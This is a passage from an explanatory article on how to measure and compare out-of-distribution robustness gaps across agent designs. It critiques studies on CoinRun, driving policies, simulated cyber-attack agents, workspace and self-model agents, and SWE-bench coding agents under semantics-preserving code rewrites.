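V is the variance in true gaps between seeds, and E is the episode variance p(1 − p) summed over the two tests. Running more episodes shrinks only the term containing E. If the true gaps of agents with the same design have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in average gaps still has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points with five seeds per design and unlimited episodes. Detecting a difference of 2 points with 80% power would take about 100 trained agents of each design.

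A fixed number of episodes is better spread over agents trained from many seeds than run with one agent. The obstacle is training time, which was about four days for a full run in the driving study described below.

### Two networks in CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) handled seeds well in an early comparison of architectures, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of a level. They compared two convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper. They trained each network for 256 million steps on each of nine amounts of training data, which were eight set sizes from 100 to 16,000 levels and an unlimited supply. They repeated everything with five seeds,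 generating new training levels each time, which produced 90 agents in total.

The training and test levels came from the same generator, so the experiment measured a train-test gap, not an OOD gap.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels | Nature-CNN gap | IMPALA-CNN gap | Difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 32.7 points | 32.8 points | −0.1 |
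| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% | 27.3 points | 18.9 points | 8.4 |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 11.8 points | 1.8 points | 10.0 |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3 points | 1.4 |

The deeper network has no advantage at 100 training levels, a large one in the middle rows, and very little at 16,000, where neither network overfits much. The differences in the middle rows are far too large to be explained by variation between seeds. A study that used only one amount of training data could have reported almost any of these results as the effect of the architecture.

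Which architecture has the larger gap can still depend on the scale. At 500 levels, Nature-CNN succeeded in 97.9% of its training levels and IMPALA-CNN in 99.2%. On new levels, Nature-CNN's success rate fell by 2.9 in log-odds and IMPALA-CNN's by 3.4, so the deeper network lost more on that scale, though it lost less in percentage points. At 4,000 levels, Nature-CNN lost more on both scales. IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels whenever it had at least 500 to train on, and that result doesn't depend on the scale.

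CoinRun also shows how much seeds can matter. Cobbe and colleagues trained five IMPALA-CNN agents on 1,000 levels each, and the agents' success rates on new levels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Because each rate was measured over 10,000 episodes, the random choice of episodes would account for only about 0.4 points. Nearly all the variation came from differences between the agents or their training levels.

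OpenAI later included CoinRun in the Procgen suite. Langosco and colleagues turned the game into a real OOD test by moving the coin. Their agents, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, often ran past it to the end.

### Driving under several changes

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) compared architectures under a true distribution shift. The policies steered a simulated car using camera images. They learned from recorded drives on rural roads, on dry summer days, with other traffic. The tests changed one, two or three of these conditions, for instance to a city, night or snow. A drive succeeded if the car completed 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, without a collision or similar failure.

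One policy used a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the next layer. A second used a convolutional network, and a third used a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate. Across all the shifted tests, the fully connected policy succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, the convolutional policy 40.4% and the transformer policy 57.2%.

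| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one frame | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional, one frame | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Convolutional with memory, 16 frames | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% |

The two single-frame policies both start at 100%, so the transformer's smaller gap doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. The difference in gaps is 22 points after one change, 16 after two and 10 after three. Both policies had the same training data and settings, and Mallak and Maalouf describe the networks as comparable in size. They ran 100 episodes in each environment, so the margin of error for the one-change difference is about 14 points even if all the data came from a single shifted environment. Episode noise is therefore unlikely to explain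 that difference.

The difference in gap may have causes other than architecture. A policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 episodes could have a true success rate as low as 97%, so a difference in skill between the two may not show at the ceiling. The transformer also took about 2.4 times as long to choose each action, so the two networks were equal in size but not in computation. Mallak and Maalouf average over several seeds and routes but don't state how many times they trained each design. If they trained each only once, some of the 22-point difference may be due to the training seeds.

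Comparing gaps can mislead when policies start from different success rates. After one change in conditions, the success rate of the transformer that saw 16 frames at a time fell by only half a percentage point, while that of the single-frame transformer fell by 37. Mallak and Maalouf therefore describe the multi-frame policies as more resilient to the first change. But the single-frame transformer still had the higher success rate after one, two and three changes. The 16-frame transformer already failed on 39% of familiar drives, so its small gap may only mean that the new conditions added few failures.

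Training data affected performance even when the architecture stayed the same. A transformer trained on five spring drives averaged 45.4% on its shifted tests, compared with 52.4% for one trained on five summer drives and 57.2% for one trained on fourteen summer drives. Mallak and Maalouf attribute the full 11.8-point rise from 45.4% to 57.2% to the larger amount of data, but the season also changed. When both policies were trained on summer drives, the rise was 4.8 points.

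The largest improvement came from supplying the transformer with features from image models already trained on huge collections of pictures. With features from one such model, BLIP-2, average success on the shifted tests was 88.5%, 31 points higher than without them. This result is useful to an engineer, but it reflects both a change in architecture and a vast amount of extra training data.

The number of changes is also a poor measure of how hard a test is. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of drives when only the scene changed, from countryside to city, but in 98.7% when the season, the weather and the other road users all changed. An average over tests with one change or three changes therefore depends heavily on which changes it includes, and so does any difference in gaps calculated from it.

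### Agents on renumbered networks

A comparison of complete agents can change so many components at once that a difference in gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, tested agents on finding certain data in a simulated company network and copying it out. The trainable agents learned on five versions of the network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses. The test used a sixth version with a semantics-preserving change: the addresses were new, but the layout, rules and goal were the same.

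| Agent | What it had besides its network | Training episodes | Success with new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of valid actions | Nothing | None | 6% |
| DQN, better version | Hand-designed features | 5,000 | 3% |
| Reptile | The same features, and practice on the test network | 100,000 | 3% |
| MAML | The same features, and practice on the test network | 100,000 | 40% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | Rules that replace addresses with roles, extra rewards, and a filter on its actions | 331,000 | 66% |
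| ReAct | A pre-trained language model and a prompt | None | 95% |

DQN and conceptual Q-learning both learn how valuable each action is in each situation. The conceptual agent refers to machines by what they do, for example "a controlled host with this service", so it never handles an address. It succeeded far more often than DQN, and Ondřej and colleagues conclude that abstraction helps. This is plausible, but the conceptual agent also had a different reward, fewer actions to consider and 66 times as many training episodes. Removing addresses from an agent's input was evidently not enough, since DQN's features contained no addresses either and it still did worse than random choice.

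MAML and Reptile make a much closer comparison. Both are meta-learning methods, which train a network so that it can adapt to a new task with a little practice. They used the same features, the same policy network and the same procedure for practising on the test network. The main difference was the rule for updating the shared starting point during training. MAML succeeded 40% of the time and Reptile 3%, a difference of 37 points with no change in architecture. Reptile's training never became stable, so these results don't establish that its update rule is worse in general. But a researcher comparing architectures trained by different methods could wrongly attribute a difference this large to architecture.

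MAML also trained for 150 episodes on the renumbered network before its test. Its result therefore measures fast adaptation, which may be what a user wants, but it isn't comparable with another agent's zero-shot score.

For most of these agents, the results don't yield an OOD gap. ReAct never trained on the five familiar networks, so the sixth was no newer to it than the others. A value-learning agent with a pre-trained text encoder scored 0% on the new network, but the paper gives its success rate on familiar networks as 100% in one place and 0% in another, so its gap could be 100 points or zero. Ondřej and colleagues also report that DQN's success rate was 28 points lower on the new network than in a same-network test. But the agents in the same-network test had trained on one network, while those tested on the new network had trained on five, so the 28-point difference reflects both the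 shift and the different training data.

The conceptual agent's result is an average over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Each seed was a repeat test of the same trained policy. If each repeat had 100 episodes, chance alone would produce a spread of about that size. The standard deviation measures how steadily this policy performs, but not how much the result would change with another training run.

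Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had unequal compute and privileges, and advise readers to treat the agents as complete designs. The table is informative when read that way. Someone choosing an agent for a newly renumbered network has good reason to choose ReAct if they can afford the language model.

### Rankings of many agents

With two designs and two tests, a single number describes the interaction. With dozens of agents and hundreds of tasks, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each kind of interaction. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to make such estimates for psychological and educational tests. Examiners can use it to judge whether a student's mark reflects the student's knowledge or a lucky match with particular questions and a particular marker. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent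 Evaluation Reliability*, asked the same question about language-model agents, with models in place of students, tasks in place of questions and scaffolds in place of markers.

They define reliability as the share of variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a ranking of models, it is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance in the models' general ability, MT the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, and MS the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, including chance. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula omits task difficulty that lowers every model's score equally, because it can't change the models' order. Only interactions can change that order, just as only the interaction remains when a researcher subtracts one gap from another.

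Suppose M and MT are both 1, MS is 0.5 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.77. Even an infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.80, because MS/s would stay the same. Four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to almost 30,000 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the reliability of the rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. A leaderboard can therefore rank whole agents reliably and still give little information about which component is responsible for an agent's rank. Adding unlimited further tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. On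 Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Using more varied tasks improved reliability much more than using more tasks. For a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of task, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This suggests that anyone comparing the robustness of two designs should test them on many different shifts. Ondřej and colleagues tested only one renumbering, and running more episodes on it would not show how the agents cope with another.

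These estimates also have wide margins of error. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many combinations of model and scaffold were missing. The leaderboard for the programming benchmark USACO, for example, had 14 of the 26 possible pairs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied generalizability theory to 80 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, reports a reliability of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, an interval wide enough that the ranking might be worthless or fairly good. Hardy and colleagues also fitted their model in log-odds, so the interactions they found are on that scale and could be larger or smaller in percentage points.

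Their analysis ranks agents by success rate, and a ranking by OOD gap would probably be less reliable. If ID and OOD accuracy vary equally across agents and their measurement errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of the difference between them:

reliability of the gap = (average reliability of the two accuracies − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

If each accuracy has a reliability of 0.9 and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across agents, the gap has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes most of the real differences between agents but keeps the errors of both measurements. The more closely OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy, as it did for many image classifiers, the more seeds and episodes a researcher needs to find out whether one design has the smaller gap.

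## Agents built with and without a workspace and a self-model

Ondřej and colleagues compared agents that differed in many components at once. Phua instead built a family of small agents that differ by roughly one module at a time, trained each design from 20 seeds, and looked for internal measurements associated with a large OOD gap. The modules are based on two theories of consciousness, which Phua uses only to suggest what a module should do. Phua stresses that the agents are not conscious.

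### Two theories and a prediction

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised modules that share one small store of information, the workspace. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines the workspace as a common space of fixed capacity in which modules exchange information. Attention selects what enters, and the contents then become available to every module. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever the workspace contains at that moment. Higher-order theories hold instead that consciousness depends on the mind monitoring its own states. For example, a person consciously sees a red key only if the mind also represents itself as seeing one.

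An engineer can use both ideas without accepting either theory. They can implement the workspace as a small shared memory, and monitoring as a self-model, which is a module that takes the agent's own internal state as input.

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) predicted that a workspace would make artificial systems more robust to out-of-distribution inputs. They proposed joining networks trained for different senses and tasks through a shared space that translates between them, so that the word "tiger" would also activate the visual features of a tiger. They expected these links to make each network's representations more meaning­ful and so improve its performance. The prediction therefore depends on the system having several kinds of input that can support one another.

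### Four designs and a memory task

| Design | Memory | What the choice of action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | The current observation |
| Recurrent | A recurrent network with 64 units | The recurrent network's state |
| Workspace | A recurrent network and four slots of 16 numbers each | The contents of all four slots |
| Workspace plus self-model | The same, with a module that summarises the agent's state | The slots or the self-model, depending on the experiment |

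All four designs use the same type of image encoder. The workspace agent writes to the first empty slot, and once the slots are full it overwrites the first slot. Nothing competes for entry, so Phua's design tests limited capacity and broadcast but leaves out the selection by attention that the theory describes.

The self-model's 89 inputs are the recurrent state, a summary of the workspace, the scores of the seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. It receives no observations directly. It compresses its inputs so heavily that its output varies along only about two independent dimensions. A separate output, computed only from the self-model, gives the agent's confidence that its answer is right.

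The main task takes place in an empty MiniGrid room of 5 by 5 squares and lasts at most 32 steps. The agent briefly receives two cues, a colour and a type of object. It then moves about the room and reports the colour at a first signal and the object at a second. The cues reach the agent only through the workspace, so a correct report depends on the workspace, but the feedforward and recurrent agents, which have no workspace, cannot know the answers.

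The agents learned by imitation. A program with full knowledge of the task solved thousands of episodes (8,000 for the robustness experiment), and each agent learned to match the program's actions. Phua preferred this to reinforcement learning because agents that explore differently could end up with different skills for reasons unrelated to their design. The self-model agents were also trained to predict whether their next report would be correct, so they differ from the workspace agents in training as well as structure.

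With all four slots available, the workspace agents made both reports correctly in 99.5% of episodes. When Phua cut the slots to two, the figure fell to 28.1%, and with no slots it was zero. The feedforward and recurrent agents chose the right action 16.1% and 15.2% of the time, barely better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven actions.

A second task tested the self-model. The agent had to classify a faint cue and bet on its answer. When Phua removed the self-model from trained agents without retraining them, their accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%, but their confidence stayed near 0.54 whether they were right or wrong. Phua compares this with blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

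### Three internal markers

Phua calls the internal measurements markers. The first, the global broadcast index, is meant to show how widely the workspace slots share information. For each slot i, the calculation finds what share of its total similarity to the other slots comes from each of them:

Pᵢ = 1 − (sum of the squared shares)

The index is the average of Pᵢ over slots and time steps. Its value depends mostly on how many slots are in use. With four slots, P is highest when the other three have equal shares, which gives 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. With two slots, the only other slot has the whole share, so P is 1 − 1² = 0. Phua reports an index of 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two, and interprets the fall as a loss of broadcast, but the formula would give nearly the same value for two slots whatever they contained.

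The second marker adapts a test used on human patients. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how hard the electrical response is to compress. A waking brain gives a more complex response than one under anaesthesia. Phua injected a burst of noise into the agent and compressed the record of its later internal states. The workspace agent scored 0.33, against 0.84 for the feedforward agent and 0.78 for the recurrent one, although it should have scored highest if more integrated systems give more complex responses. Phua presents this as a negative result, and suggests that a shared store makes an agent's states more alike and that an agent failing at random can look complex. The robustness analysis therefore uses the complexity on correct trials minus the complexity on incorrect ones.

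The third marker, confidence discrimination, is the probability that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen correct answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the agent's confidence does not indicate whether its answer is correct. Agents with a self-model averaged 0.92 on the betting task, and those without one score about 0.5.

The last two markers can't be calculated for an agent that never makes a mistake, because both compare right answers with wrong ones. In one control analysis, Phua gave a few such agents a confidence score of 0.5, the score for an agent whose confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

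### Higher markers and larger gaps

Phua calculates the OOD gap from the accuracy of the agents' decisions and adds the markers one at a time to a regression that predicts the gap.

| Markers in the regression | Share of the variation in OOD gap explained |
|---|---|
| Broadcast index | About 15% |
| Broadcast index and complexity contrast | About 17% |
| All three | About 37% |

The broadcast index alone correlates with the gap at about 0.39. The complexity contrast adds about 2 percentage points to the variation explained, and confidence discrimination adds about 19. Agents with higher markers, including more broadcast and more informative confidence, lost more accuracy after the shift. This seems at first to contradict VanRullen and Kanai's prediction.

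However, the paper doesn't describe how the shifted test differs from training, so a reader can't tell whether the shift was a new arrangement of cues or a completely different room. It also gives no ID or OOD accuracy for any of the designs, which makes it impossible to calculate a retention ratio or compare agents of equal accuracy.

The missing accuracies matter because a floor effect could produce the correlation by itself. If the test used the same wiring as the main task, the feedforward and recurrent agents could lose only 1 or 2 points before reaching chance level, while a workspace agent at 90.7% could lose 76. Any shift that lowered the workspace agents' accuracy by more than 2 points would give them the larger gap. The analysis also included agents whose workspace Phua had disabled, which got only 14.1% of their report decisions right in the main task, also chance level.

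The floor could even hide a benefit of the workspace. Suppose that a recurrent agent with access to the cues would fall from 90% to 50% after a shift, and a workspace agent from 90% to 70%. The workspace would have halved the loss. But if the experimenter withholds the cues from the recurrent agent, it scores about 14% on both tests and has a gap of zero. The workspace agent's gap is still 20 points, so the workspace appears to make agents less robust.

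Phua set a minimum standard, keeping only seeds whose agents matched the solver's action on more than 95% of steps in new episodes. But reports make up only about 3% of steps, so an agent could pass by moving around the room correctly and still get every report wrong. The standard therefore doesn't rule out a floor effect on reports.

Another possibility is that the workspace had a real effect. In a separate test, Phua showed agents a series of distracting stimuli after a cue. With four slots, the trace of the cue survived four distractors and then disappeared when the agent overwrote its slot. With two slots, it disappeared after two. If the shifted test had more distractors or longer delays than training, a memory that overwrites old contents could fail suddenly where another design would not. We would need to know how the test differed from training to tell whether this explanation could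 apply.

### Markers that identify the design

A second problem with the correlation is that the broadcast index comes close to recording only whether an agent has a workspace. Phua sets the index to zero for every agent without a working workspace, which is reasonable, since such an agent broadcasts nothing. Agents with all four slots in use score at most about 0.67, and the workspace agents averaged near the maximum, at 0.65 or 0.66. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the two groups have different average gaps, which the floor could explain.

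The broadcast index can show whether an agent has a workspace, and confidence discrimination can show whether it has a self-model. Together, the two markers can sort the agents into groups with no workspace, only a workspace, or both modules. A regression on the markers may then do little more than assign each agent its group's average gap. Phua acknowledges this problem for confidence, warning that its contribution is not independent evidence, and treats the other two markers combined as the main result. They explain only 17% of the variation, nearly all of it through the broadcast index.

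The reported figures are also inconsistent. For the regression with all three markers, Phua gives a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gaps. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so it should be 62% rather than the reported 37%. A second correlation, 0.62, comes from predicting each case with a regression fitted to the others, and its square is 38%. The reported 37% may be a version of this figure. If so, the table mixes two kinds of estimate, because the 15% for the broadcast index is the square of an ordinary correlation, 0.39. If the table used ordinary correlations throughout, confidence discrimination would add about 45 points instead of 19, and the result would depend even more on the marker that identifies self-model agents.

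Leaving out one case at a time is also a weak test of prediction if each case is a single trained agent. The other agents of the same design remain in the regression, so it has already been fitted to that design's typical gap. Predicting the gap for a design left out of the regression entirely would be much stronger evidence that the markers measure something general.

### Noise inside the agent

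A different robustness test in the same experiment gave a much clearer result. Phua added random noise to the workspace slots after the agent wrote to them and before it used them to choose an action, then found the noise level at which report accuracy fell to 75%. The slots' normal contents have a standard deviation of 1, so a noise level of 0.04 is 4% of their usual variation.

| Agent | Noise level at which accuracy falls to 75% |
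|---|---|
| Workspace | About 0.04 |
| Workspace, with two standard methods against overfitting | 0.033 |
| Workspace, with noise added during training | 0.035 |
| Workspace plus self-model | Above 0.50 |
| Workspace plus self-model, with actions bypassing the self-model | Above 0.50 |

The workspace agent fell from 100% to close to chance at a noise level of 0.10, while the self-model agent was still above 80% at 0.50, the highest level tested. The self-model agent was therefore the most robust to noise, but it belongs to the group whose high confidence scores went with larger OOD gaps. Phua treats noise and distribution shift as separate ways to fail, and a developer who tested only one of them could easily choose the wrong design for the other.

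Phua attributes the workspace agent's fragility to its policy reading the slots directly, which lets noise pass straight to the action. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the control agent in the last row of the table also has a policy that reads the slots directly, bypassing the self-model, and it remains robust. Phua therefore attributes the robustness to the whole family of agents and not to compression by the self-model.

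The extra training objective is a likely explanation. Learning to predict its own mistakes may push an agent to store the two possible answers further apart in the workspace, so that a little noise can't turn one into the other. The experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't include a workspace agent that had no self-model but was trained on the same objective.

In a pilot with five seeds, Phua tried to separate the effect of the self-model from that of compression in general by replacing the self-model with an ordinary small network that compressed the workspace into 64 numbers. These agents averaged 88% accuracy without noise but fell to 75% at a noise level of 0.023, so compression alone gave no protection. Two of the five self-model agents in the same pilot fell to 75% at a noise level of about 0.17, which is four times the workspace agent's limit but far below the 0.50 that the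 main comparison gives for this family of agents. Some seeds of the self-model design are apparently much less robust than the overall result suggests.

Phua also tried a self-model without a workspace, adding noise to the recurrent network's state instead. This agent had to receive the cues directly, and it averaged 80% accuracy, with large differences between seeds. An agent therefore needs access to the cues, which the plain recurrent agent did not have, but it can do the task reasonably well without a workspace.

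### Other tests of a workspace

Phua's agents don't test the mechanism that VanRullen and Kanai had in mind, because the agents have one visual encoder and no second sense to compensate when vision becomes unreliable.

In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) gave an agent with a workspace a picture of a coloured shape and a list of numbers describing the shape's position, size, colour and other properties. The agent had to move the shape to the centre of the picture and turn it upright. Maytié and colleagues report that it still performed well when they removed either the picture or the numbers, and that the agents they compared it with did not.

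This is a real change in the agent's observations, and the result is in the predicted direction. But before the agent learned the task, Maytié and colleagues had trained its workspace to reconstruct the picture from the numbers alone, and vice versa. A missing input was therefore less of a shift for this workspace than it would be for a network that had always received both. The experiment is stronger evidence for combining a workspace with this kind of training than for the workspace alone.

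In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) tested a network on numbers outside its training range. The network adds two numbers and gives the last digit of the sum. It has an input module, an increment module that adds one to a digit, and an output module. A controller learns which module to connect to the workspace at each step. To add three to a digit, the network should read the digit, use the increment module three times, and output the answer. In one test, the network was trained on adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 8 or 9.

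Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen found that the workspace network did significantly better on unseen additions than an LSTM and a transformer in every condition except adding 8 after training on 1 to 7. They tuned the training settings of all three networks with the same search, and the workspace network had the fewest parameters. They also found that the workspace network's internal state moved up one digit at a time, whereas the other two networks seemed to recall memorised answers.

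The comparison favours the workspace network, because Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built its middle module by hand for these tests. The network only had to learn how many times to use a correct operation it already had, while the competing models had to learn arithmetic from examples. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also trained a version that learned to increase a digit from examples. It reached 90% accuracy on pictures of digits, but they did not test it on unseen additions. The result is good evidence that the right built-in operation helps a network extrapolate, but much weaker evidence of what a workspace would contribute if every module had to be learned.

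Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built the competition for access that Phua's design leaves out. At each step, a network's modules compete to write to a few shared slots, which all of them then read. In a test of predicting how balls bounce, five slots gave the lowest error, 0.035, compared with 0.083 for a version in which modules communicate in pairs. Two slots gave 0.135 and ten gave 0.080, so the benefit depended on the number of slots.

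The workspace helped less in some other tasks. On tracking a hidden object in video, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%, about the size of the variation between runs. In Atari, agents were trained on one game and then for 10 million steps on another, so this was not a zero-shot test. Those with a workspace scored a median of 11% higher on the second game than those without. Goyal and colleagues' results give reason to expect that the details of a workspace matter, and that a finding about Phua's simple slots may not apply to a workspace with competition.

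### What a decisive experiment would report

Phua describes the statistical results as proof of concept. With 20 seeds per design, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. If the gaps of agents with the same design have a standard deviation of 5 points, 0.9 standard deviations is about 4.5 points. Phua adds that the tasks are simple and that agents trained by reinforcement learning might behave differently. Phua also describes the link between the combined markers and noise tolerance as a consistency check within this family of agents, not a general predictive model.

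A stronger version could use much of the same equipment. Every agent would see the cues, so that designs without a workspace could learn the task. The researcher would test every combination of three features: a workspace, a self-model, and training to predict one's own mistakes. That makes eight designs, or 160 agents at 20 seeds per design. All eight are possible because an agent without a self-model can still learn to predict its mistakes through a confidence output attached to its recurrent state or its workspace. Comparing the designs would show whether this training protects agents from noise without a self-model.

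Each shifted test would change one thing, such as the length of the delay, the number of distractors, the size of the room or the pairing of colours with objects. For each test, the study would report every agent's ID and OOD accuracy, the chance level, and the score of a reference agent trained on the shifted version. If a workspace is fragile because its contents get overwritten, the workspace agents should lose much more accuracy than the recurrent ones when distractors outnumber slots, and about the same amount when only the room grows.

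Researchers need to test the markers separately, in agents that share a design but have different marker values. If, among workspace agents with equal ID accuracy, those with more informative confidence still had larger OOD gaps, the marker would help predict the gap even when the design is known. The broadcast index would need a new formula first, because the present one hardly varies when the number of slots is fixed.

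## Language-model agents: the model and its scaffold

The workspace and self-model in Phua's agents were parts of one network, which learned as a whole. A language-model agent usually combines a model trained by one company with a scaffold that someone else may have written, and either can make the agent fail. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with test results for 15 agents, reports that agents in one of its scaffolds failed every task that came with an Excel file because a software component was missing. Any model in that scaffold would have seemed unable to read spreadsheets.

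An OOD gap measures the robustness of a particular model in a particular scaffold. A researcher would want to see a small gap in several scaffolds before calling the model itself robust, and with several models before crediting the scaffold.

### Changing the form of a known task

Many evaluators who can't see a model's training data change the form of a well-known task without changing its meaning. The resulting drop in success measures sensitivity to form. Treating it as an OOD gap assumes that the model was trained on the original form but not the altered one.

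Much of this work uses SWE-bench, a collection of real issues, such as bugs, from public software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of an issue, and has to edit the code so that certain tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people have checked. Because the projects are popular and public, their code and the fixes may well be in a model's training data.

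In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence of this. They revealed each issue to a model a piece at a time, without any code, and human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not been given. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified showed clear signs of leakage, such as the names of the affected files. For more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests. The first half of the assumption therefore looks reasonable for this benchmark, but the second half is less certain, since an altered program may still look like thousands of others the model has read.

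### Fourteen ways to rewrite working code

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (August 2026) tested in *A Jagged Frontier* whether coding agents could still fix issues after a program had rewritten the surrounding code. They wrote 14 changes that leave the code's behaviour the same. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as renaming a local variable, or swapping the two branches of an "if" statement and reversing its condition. Others are unnatural, such as splitting a piece of text in two and joining it again. Two of the changes plant decoys, which are pieces of code that have no effect but contain a word from the issue, so that they turn up when the agent searches for that word.

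To check that the changes were harmless, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one throughout three projects and ran about 43,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before. They then altered the code for 54 issues, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with more complex issues. Each altered version used three of the 14 changes and typically affected about 7% of the lines. The files that needed fixing were always eligible for changes, so the alterations were not confined to code the agent would never read.

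The agents used one of four models (Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B) in one of two scaffolds. The simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, has a command line as its only tool and adds everything that happens to a single record. OpenCode has 13 tools and can pass parts of the job to subagents, each with its own record. Across two benchmarks, this gives 16 configurations. Every agent attempted every issue 20 times with the original code and once with each of 20 altered versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

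Running each altered version only once may look careless, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But it is the best use of a fixed number of runs, just as a fixed number of episodes is better spread over many seeds than run with one agent. If σ² is the variance in the chance of success between altered versions, and ν is the average variance between attempts at the same version, then R runs with K attempts per version give an average success rate with variance

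(K × σ² + ν) / R

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time overall, with σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.12. Twenty versions with one attempt each give a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, while four versions with five attempts each give 12.6.

### Small drops that depend on the scaffold

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so the changes clearly did some harm, though it was mostly small. The average drop over all 16 configurations was about 2.2 points, and the largest mean drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

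The models' robustness ranking depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent but 0.5 in OpenCode. The benchmark also mattered, as Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent lost only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a joint property of the model, the scaffold and the workload.

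The conclusion that rankings change between scaffolds is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the changes did harm. It depends on differences between drops, which have larger errors than the single drops that the six significant results compare with zero. If all four models really lost about 2 points in every scaffold, chance would still put them in a different order in each one. If Qwen's success rates were close to the average for each scaffold, and all the issues were equally hard, the difference of 5.3 points between its two drops would have a 95% margin of about 6 points. The issues are not equally hard, which makes the true margin smaller, so Qwen's difference may well be real. The evidence for differences of 1 or 2 points between models is much weaker.

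Averaged over the four models, the simpler scaffold lost less on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Success with original code | Mean drop | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points | 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points | 18% |

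Mahmud and colleagues describe mini-SWE agent as consistently more robust than OpenCode, and its score did fall by fewer percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the difference was only half a point, which is tiny compared with the likely error, and mini-SWE agent's failures grew by a slightly larger proportion because it started with fewer. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode lost more by either measure. The two scaffolds differ in their tools, subagents and handling of past work, so even a clear advantage would not show which feature was responsible.

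Three of the 26 issues account for about two thirds of the largest drop, 6.7 points, and on one of them the success rate fell by 50 points. On the other 23, it fell by about 2.5 points on average. Results for single issues are very uncertain, however, because with 20 runs in each condition only changes of roughly 25 points or more are detectable. MiniMax in OpenCode improved by 55 points on one issue after the code was changed, but that single result does not show that rewriting code helps agents in general.

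The choice of issues also affects the size of the drop. Mahmud and colleagues picked issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, since an agent's score can't drop on an issue it always fails. This is sensible, but the average drop over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller. Lucky first successes didn't inflate the starting score, because the 20 runs with the original code were all new.

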